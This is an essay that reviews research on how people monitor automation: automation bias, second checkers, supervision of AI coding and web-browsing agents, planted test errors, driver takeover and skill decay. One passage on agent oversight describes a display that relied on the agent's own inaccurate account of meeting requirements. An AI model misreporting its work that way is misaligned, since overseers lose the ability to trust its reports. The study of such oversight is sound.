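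When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel. This suggests that complacency depends partly on how a busy person divides their attention. People with several tasks tend to neglect the automated one.

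This seems to contradict Mackworth, whose watchers had only one job and still got worse. But his sessions were four times as long, and his signals may have been harder to see. Boredom and busyness probably both reduce detection, which makes the operator's job hard to design, because giving the operator more to do may relieve boredom but lead to neglect of the monitoring.

### An aid that is sometimes wrong

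Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, people fail to respond to a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives a full account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centered, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. The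 map and gauge events totaled 100.

Half of the students also had an automatic aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right, so they could catch its failures by checking the gauges and the map.

| Events | Average handled with the aid | Average handled without it |
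|---|---|---|
| 88 routine events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six. (The last figure in the third row is a subtraction from the totals.)

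The published abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but by the totals in Skitka's report, people with the aid did better. The two statements count different events. People with the aid handled about 11 more routine events correctly than people without it, but about 6 fewer of the 12 events that the aid got wrong. On these figures, the aid does more harm than good if an event it gets wrong matters more than about 1.8 times as much as a routine one. In a real cockpit, such an event may matter a thousand times more than a routine one, but a certified system also gets far fewer than 12 events in 100 wrong. The experiment shows that the harm exists, but its size in any particular workplace depends on how often the aid is wrong there and how much those events matter, and a laboratory experiment cannot measure either.

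The aid was right 94 percent of the time, but its users estimated only 81 or 82 percent. They followed it despite underestimating it, so blind faith does not explain the errors. Nor did they use the aid to free themselves for other tasks, since they steered no better than the students without it and found the work just as hard.

Skitka's report considers two possibilities, that people may act before they look at the gauge or that they may look at it and give the aid more weight. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2012), however, people called up the information that would have revealed an error, failed to find the error, and did not know afterward what the information had been. Sarter and colleagues (2007) recorded the eye movements of airline pilots and found that most of them scanned the display that shows the autopilot's current mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for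 that stage of the flight.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that people trust the machine too much and that training would correct this, when several different mechanisms can produce the same missed fault. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supports their objection. Training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction can remind people of the training, but nothing prompts them to remember it when the machine gives no alert.

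### Adding a second checker

In the same experiment, two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Employers often respond to missed errors by adding a second checker. If each checker misses 20 percent of faults, and they miss them independently, both will miss only 4 percent. The members of these crews had evidently not checked independently.

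One possible reason is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task when they work in a team than when they work alone. It tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is good at the task, and when one person's work duplicates another's. All three conditions hold for a second checker who follows a competent first one.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) had pairs of people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person checked less and less often when they saw that the first made almost no mistakes, and then missed more of the defects that the first had let through than people who did the whole check alone.

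Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and faulty soldering. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long. One group worked alone. The other received boards with red marks around the defects, which the researchers had chosen in advance but presented as the results of a robot arm's inspection. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session and 19 of the 24 in the last quarter.

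Both groups uncovered around 90 percent of the picture area and spent about 19 seconds on each board at the start and 11 at the end. Both said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Yet of the five defects the robot missed, the students who worked with it found an average of 3.3, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

The statistical evidence for this gap is modest. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029, apparently from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

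Even if the gap is real, loafing may not explain it. Cymek and colleagues had predicted that students would search less of each board or search it faster, but the students did neither. The researchers suggest that the students kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing".

The red marks could have had the same effect. Students who worked alone never saw any marks. For students who worked with the robot, a mark drew attention to one spot, and a board without marks looked free of defects before they had searched it. These students also had nothing left to find on the first 240 boards, while those working alone were finding about 19 defects in every 80. By the time the robot missed a defect, the students working with it had been searching for an hour or so without finding anything, which is close to the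 situation Mackworth studied. Both explanations could hold even if the students didn't think of the robot as a teammate or care less about the result.

Two more groups would help to separate the explanations. One would see the same marks but be told that a simple image filter had made them, with no partner involved. The other would be told that a robot was also checking the boards, but would not see its marks. The group with the hidden marks should miss more if people loaf because they have a partner, whereas the filter group should miss more if the marks steer attention. Until someone runs that comparison, the marks seem the better explanation for the robot experiment, because neither measured effort nor felt responsibility differed. Loafing is a more convincing explanation for Cymek and Manzey's pairs, who did check less often, although they too could see the first person's results. Onnasch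 and Panayotidis (2020) had earlier found no loafing in people's output. Their participants filled gift bags with colored cotton balls as quickly and accurately with a robot or human partner as alone, and only their reports of their own effort hinted at a difference.

A robot and a half-attentive student together found more defects than a student working alone. Students working alone found about 80 percent of the 96 defects, or about 77. The robot marked 91, and its partners found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 94 if they left the correct marks in place. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against automated inspection, but it is evidence against calculating the safety of a double check as if the two checkers worked independently.

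### Telling people that they are accountable

Employers may try to get people to check more by telling them they will be held accountable for the outcome. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors.

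The result was less encouraging with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not significantly affect their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

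The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking more only when they went back through their data, and it is a correlation. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more. If so, an employer could not make pilots careful by making them feel accountable. Feeling responsible isn't enough in any case, since the students who inspected boards after the robot felt as responsible as those who worked alone.

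The pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing cues that they expected. When an investigator asks a crew what their instruments showed, their answers may therefore include cues that never appeared.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over more of the job and moves from gathering information toward choosing and carrying out actions. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. When the automation failed, people using more automated systems did worse, and they also understood less of what was going on. These losses seemed most likely once a system moved from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action.

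Bainbridge would predict this trade-off, and it gives designers a usable rule that the machine can analyze, but they should be careful about letting it recommend. The boiler operator would fare better with a display that shows an unusual demand for feedwater than with one that recommends which valve to open.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the rule holds outside simple laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they studied experienced operators in realistic nuclear power plant simulators and did not find the expected trade-off. Unlike a student who has had ten minutes of practice and has only the screen to rely on, these operators know how a plant behaves before the automation is switched on and can fall back on procedures, alarms and colleagues.

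Their objection is serious, because a nuclear control room is much closer to the workplaces people want to draw conclusions about. But researchers can seldom recruit many licensed operators, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The safest reading is that the trade-off is real for people who know little about a process beyond what the automation shows them. Many people who supervise AI agents may be in that position, though few nuclear operators are.

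### Supervising a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote code. Each participant completed six short Python programming tasks. The researchers controlled the agent's first output for each task. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing the work over, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

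In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance would not be zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the other 43.

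| Where the attempt stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Laziness explains very little of this. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more checking than the task required. More than half of the failures came from checks that were too general to reveal the defect. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so they could have avoided their mistakes by glancing at them. A programmer has no such gauge and has to think of what might be wrong, devise a test that would show it, and read the result correctly. Paying more attention does not by itself accomplish any of these steps.

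People mostly did not know that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. These ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own checks, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. A manager deciding whether to review a piece of work again would do better to ask whether the person checked it more or less than usual than to ask whether they are sure of it.

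More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If further studies confirm these results, practice in delegating work does not teach people to check it, and Bainbridge was right to worry about supervisors who have never done the job by hand.

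The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements and heart rates, but neither reliably showed when someone had stopped checking properly. Participants who fixed the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though fixing it also takes time. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing. Rating supervisors by their keystrokes might therefore penalize those who stop to think.

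Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps only until it next succeeds. When the task with the silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When the agent had done one correct task in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Across the whole experiment, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40 percent) than before one (39 percent).

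### A better view of what the agent did

An obvious remedy is to show the supervisor more clearly what the agent has done. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this with an agent that browses the web for a user. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used an existing display that listed every step the agent took, with summaries and screenshots. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer. Participants complained that there was too much to read.

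Shorter displays brought a different problem in the second study, which compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants correctly judged only 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text summary linked to its sources, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. It usually was, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps, and a flowchart does not show how each step was carried out.

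The third study tested an improved checklist that linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new display and 72.9 percent with the old one, a difference of only two correct judgments (37 of 48 against 35 of 48).

When people accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it with the new display (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). This difference is also uncertain because there were so few participants, but a plausible cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display put a green check mark next to that requirement. A display that compared the agent's answer with some other source would be more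 useful, just as a second alarm adds little when both alarms use the same sensor.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the annotations by hand. Because participants could search the web freely, many redid the task themselves. Few people would do this in everyday use, as some participants said.

### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss faults because they rarely see any, an employer can add some. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses several could then take a break, move to other work or retrain. Airports already use similar tests, in which software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and the screener learns afterward that it was a test.

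Planting errors could make people look harder, because there would be more to find. Suppose one in every 1,000 pieces of an agent's work contains a serious fault, and the employer plants faults in another 20. A perfect checker would then find a fault in about one piece in 48 instead of one in 1,000. The employer could also use planted errors to measure how well people check, which confidence ratings evidently do not measure.

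The evidence that planted errors make people look harder is indirect. Parasuraman's participants watched an automatic routine more closely when its reliability kept changing. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. One participant, who had failed a task they thought they had passed, decided there might be "a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Planted errors are meant to produce that state of mind. But everyone saw their results, so the improvement may have come from practice. And if suspicion fades after one success, an employer would have to plant errors very often to maintain it.

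*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites two airport studies, by Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) and by Buser and colleagues (2025). Both examine how well planted images measure a screener's performance, not whether planting them helps screeners find more. Measuring performance takes many planted errors, because a checker who catches 80 percent of faults in the long run will still catch three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. Getting the estimate to within about 8 percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors, which would be spread across 5,000 pieces of work at the rate of 20 in 1,000.

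The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. In the coding experiment, participants resolved the defect in 75 percent of cases on the billing task but only 8 percent on another. An employer who planted only errors like the missing refund would conclude that the checkers were doing well. Checkers may also learn what planted errors look like and search for those. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges this danger and warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

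Someone also has to remove the planted errors. This is easy with a false image on a baggage scanner's screen, because the object was never in the bag. Faulty code is riskier, because it could end up in the product if both the checker and the record of planted errors failed.

Planted errors are still worth trying wherever they are easy to remove, mainly as a way to measure checking. An employer that plants a few hundred realistic errors will at least learn how many its checkers miss. None of these experiments compares people who encounter planted errors in their daily work with people who don't, so the claim that planted errors keep people alert remains a reasonable guess.

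### From the laboratory to the job

An experiment can show that one change in how people work makes them miss more faults, but not how many faults people miss in a real control room. Nearly everything else about the job is different there, and some of those differences increase the number of missed faults while others reduce it.

Faults are far more common in the laboratory than in real work. Skitka's aid was wrong about 12 events in 100, the robot missed about one defect in 19, and the coding agent started with faulty code in four tasks out of six. Researchers have little choice, because at one fault in 1,000 most participants would finish without seeing any. People who see faults often should be more alert than people who almost never see them, so in this respect the experiments probably overstate how well operators perform.

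Low stakes probably make participants look worse at checking than they would be at work. Most of Skitka's and Cymek's students took part for course credit, and nobody would rely on their instruments for a real flight or use their circuit boards. A participant in the coding experiment said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the work were serious. But participants also know they are being studied, and Cymek and colleagues suspect that this makes loafing harder to produce in a laboratory.

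Students also lack operators' years of practice, so a short experiment with them cannot test skill decay, and they lack the knowledge of the plant that could make up for a poor display. The experiments with professionals do not offer a simple way to correct for these differences. Pilots made automation errors in Mosier's simulator, while the nuclear operators did not show the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues had found.

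The short duration of these experiments is their hardest limitation to overcome. Mackworth's watch lasted two hours, Skitka's trials a little over one, and the circuit board task about 90 minutes. Parasuraman's participants became complacent within 20 minutes, but an operator may spend ten years with the same controller. Over that time, the operator could stop checking it altogether, but could also learn which of its readings to distrust in cold weather, which student participants had no chance to do.

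## Tests of taking over control, and of the skill it needs

Someone who has noticed a fault may still have to take control. Most research on this takeover, when direct control passes from the machine to a person, concerns cars that drive themselves part of the time. For example, the driver of such a car may be reading on the highway when a chime signals them to take over because the lane markings end a few hundred meters ahead.

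### More than a hand on the wheel

The driver has to notice the chime, look up, and work out where the other cars are and why the chime sounded. Then they have to decide whether to brake or steer, get their hands and feet to the controls, and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same stages. Some can overlap, since the driver may be moving their hands while still searching the road. After first touching the brake, the driver still has to stabilize the car, which means dealing with whatever prompted the chime and returning to ordinary driving.

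Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers measure "takeover time" in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Drivers get their hands back to the wheel in about the same time in simple and complicated situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The time they take to touch the wheel therefore reveals little about whether they have understood the road ahead.

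Even a deliberate input can come before the driver is ready. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then could do nothing else to avoid a collision. A driver who swerves blindly after one second also scores better on reaction time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes after three.

### Losing track of the situation

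The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have not been following a process closely take over slowly or poorly. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people make decisions. When the expert system failed, people had to decide for themselves. Slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. The amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

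The out-of-the-loop problem could have several causes, including lost skill, inattention and poorer feedback. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from active to passive processing. A person has to know which roads are closed to choose a route, but can watch a program choose one without knowing. If they are right, the problem can arise within a single session, long before people forget how to do the task.

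It also suggests a remedy: leaving some of the decisions to the person. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate ways of dividing a task between person and computer for this purpose. The drawback is that people still do work the machine could have done.

### How long drivers take

For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume control of a simulated car when there was no emergency. The car was traveling at 70 miles per hour, and the drivers had been either monitoring it or reading a newspaper. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Reading made them slower and their times more varied.

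Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends both on how fast people can act and on how much time they think they have.

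At 30 meters per second (about 67 miles per hour), a car covers 90 meters in 3 seconds and 300 meters in 10. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest response would take 771 meters at that speed. If the driver then brakes hard, slowing by 7 meters per second every second, the car needs a further

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 64 meters

to stop. The driver who took 3 seconds needs about 154 meters in all, and the one who took 10 needs about 364.

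An average takeover time doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and they are the most likely to crash. If nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12, their average is 3 seconds. A system that allows 7 seconds gives drivers more than twice the average, but one in ten still can't take over in time. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers who ran the newspaper experiment urged designers to plan for the range of times for this reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread grew with the average (a correlation of 0.82). The true spread is probably wider than the published one, because the averages left out drivers who never responded.

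Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing one experiment with another.

| What differed | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver was holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| The driver had a visual task but nothing in their hands | 0.29 seconds longer |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
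| The request used sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| The driver was taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The last row also affects how to read the overall mean of 2.72 seconds, because most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, while a driver on a real highway may not have had to take over for months.

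Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite data from four car manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers and calculate an average of just 1.14 seconds, but those drivers may have been expecting trouble, unlike a driver reading a newspaper.

### How much warning a car can give

Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over control. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average exceeded the measured takeover time by 6 seconds. Most of the time budget is thus for carrying out the maneuver and steadying the car after the driver's first input.

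A driver who is warned earlier may see nothing wrong and take the warning for a false alarm, so more warning time is not always better. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over in the current traffic, and add a margin. The driver's gaze and hand position would help most with the prediction. The idea still needs testing, and it can only work if the car detects the trouble early enough.

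Current cars may not give drivers enough time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane keeping could not handle. On average, one car alerted the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 30 meters per second, a car travels about 17 and 14 meters in those times. Almost nobody in the simulator experiments could have responded in time.

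### Eyes on the obstacle

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested whether drivers who watch the road throughout avoid these problems. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiments, which took place on a Swedish track. In the obstacle test, 76 people supervised a car that appeared to drive itself, with a safety driver in the back seat ready to take over. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometers per hour for half an hour without trouble. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

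Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road. They had all heard beforehand that the system had limits and that they had to intervene. The instructions gave objects in the lane as an example.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos to see what each driver did. The obstacle first came into view over the crest of a hill, about 11 seconds ahead. The lead vehicle then hid it until it was 3 seconds, or 60 meters, ahead. A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel during those seconds, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Afterward, 95 percent of them said they had expected the car to act.

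Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no measurable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to, and the two groups began steering at about the same moment. A driver who believes the car is about to swerve has no reason to turn the wheel, even with both hands on it.

All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, as did 25 who avoided it. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. These answers are not strong evidence that trust causes crashes, because the researchers asked about trust after the obstacle. A driver who has just hit something may explain the crash by saying they trusted the car, and one who has just steered around it may feel that they never did. The drivers' lack of action is better evidence, because the cameras recorded it at the time.

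### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring systems use cameras or sensors in the wheel to check whether the driver is paying attention. The Volvo experiments show the limits of such checks, since a camera would have found nothing wrong with most of the drivers in the last seconds before they crashed. It might have detected a problem earlier in the drive, because about 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. Others had stared fixedly at the center of the road or responded slowly to reminders. Monitoring may therefore be more useful for identifying a driver who is becoming disengaged than for confirming that one is ready to take over.

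Hands-on rules may also help with other kinds of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), who required drivers to hold the wheel if they had ignored reminders to look at the road. More of these drivers corrected the car when it drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver holding the wheel can make the small correction a drifting car needs almost at once, whereas a driver facing an obstacle first has to realize that the car will not avoid it.

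de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology would reverse the roles. The person drives, and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. The car does not announce when this backup is active, so that drivers are less likely to depend on it. The appeal of the design is that the person stays in the loop by driving and the machine does the vigilant waiting, which suits it better. But it gives up the convenience for which people buy automated cars.

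### Which flying skills last

A driver can lose track of the road within half an hour, but skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, takes months or years. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

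Airline pilots now fly constantly but leave much of the work to the autopilot and the flight computer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with different parts of the automation switched off. Only two of the pilots ever practiced with both the autopilot and its on-screen steering guidance turned off, but the group still flew reasonably well by hand. On arrival, for example, they strayed from an assigned altitude in 10 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of this size.

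The pilots had more trouble with navigation. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterward. Fifteen tuned the radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the older equipment. They made the serious errors when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build and keep updating this picture in their heads, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

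The researchers also gave the pilots false instrument readings and turned off the warnings that would normally report such a fault. All 16 noticed a problem with the altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, as they did on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, 15 of the 16 followed them until the aircraft warned of a stall. Half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

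Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates keep the skill. But weaker pilots may find it harder to concentrate, and a correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

A larger weakness of the experiment is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation. They may have navigated poorly because they had forgotten how, or because they were never as good at it as they remembered. The 1971 experiment tested the same people before and after and found the same pattern, which makes forgetting the more likely explanation. Bainbridge's prediction of skill loss therefore holds better for thinking, such as working out which valve to close, than for handling, such as closing it.

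### Doctors without their assistant

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when doctors get used to this help and then work without it.

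Four Polish centers introduced such a program in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The examinations were done by 19 doctors, who had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

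This is an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the figure, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the centers introduced AI. More of the later patients had sedation, and the reasons for referral also differed, though nobody had recorded the reason for more than a third of all patients. All four centers introduced AI within three weeks of one another, and the study had no comparison center without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

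Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practiced for an average of 27 years. They may instead have come to expect a mark on the screen and searched less actively when the program was off, much as the Volvo drivers expected the car to steer. Such a habit might disappear within days of switching the program off for good, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which suggests that the growths they missed were less dangerous, although advanced adenomas were too rare to be sure.

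Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study a reassuring signal about computer-aided detection. A trial could settle the disagreement by giving the program to some doctors and not to others, then testing all of them without it.

A program can be worth using even if it reduces unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gained 8.1 points whenever the program was on and lost 6 whenever it was off, its overall detection rate would rise if it used the program in more than about 43 percent of examinations. The two figures come from different patients, so this is only a rough guide. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the program fails when nobody is used to searching without it.

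Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators applies to medicine too. The Polish doctors had experience from thousands of unaided examinations, which a doctor who trains with the program from the first day will not have.

### Practice as a remedy

The one-second gain on a second takeover suggests that practice helps drivers, at least within the same experiment, but it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of designing more elaborate alarms, and would ban handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent.

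Rules that limit how long pilots can go without flying don't ensure that they practice every skill. American pilots who fly on instruments may go no more than six months without doing so, a limit that reflects the early research on forgetting. But Casner's pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, and none of them ever practiced navigating by radio beacon alone. A rule against inactivity would not have made them practice it. The rule would have to name the skill, and to practice navigation, pilots would have to switch off the computer as well as the autopilot.

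Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the false readings no better than other pilots, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Casner and colleagues propose more practice in navigation and diagnosis, on desktop simulators if necessary, and closer monitoring of the automation in flight. Their experiment tested neither proposal, and they doubt that people can learn to monitor a system better when it rarely fails.

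### Stopping instead of handing over

If people take over slowly and unreliably, a designer can try to make the takeover unnecessary by having the machine bring itself to a safe state and wait when it reaches its limits. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites researchers who found that in some situations drivers could hardly ever stabilize the car, and who recommended that it stop without asking them to take over.

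A car is well suited to this, because a parked car needs nobody to control it. From 30 meters per second, a gentle stop at 2 meters per second squared takes 15 seconds and 225 meters. The person can then spend ten minutes deciding what to do, and a remote assistant can help. The car should reach the shoulder if it can, because a car stopped in a highway lane is the same kind of obstacle that the Volvo drivers hit. The car must also detect the problem before it can respond by stopping. The Volvo test car gave no warning because it was meant to behave like a real system that could not detect the obstacle.

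An AI agent can usually pause too, but if it stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave some records in the old system and some in the new.

A nuclear reactor can shut itself down within seconds by inserting rods that stop the chain reaction. The operators then have to keep the fuel cool, because it goes on producing heat. The heat is about 6 percent of full power immediately after shutdown and still around half a percent a day later, which is 15 megawatts for a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power. Cooling the fuel is less urgent than stopping the chain reaction, provided that the pumps and their power supply work.

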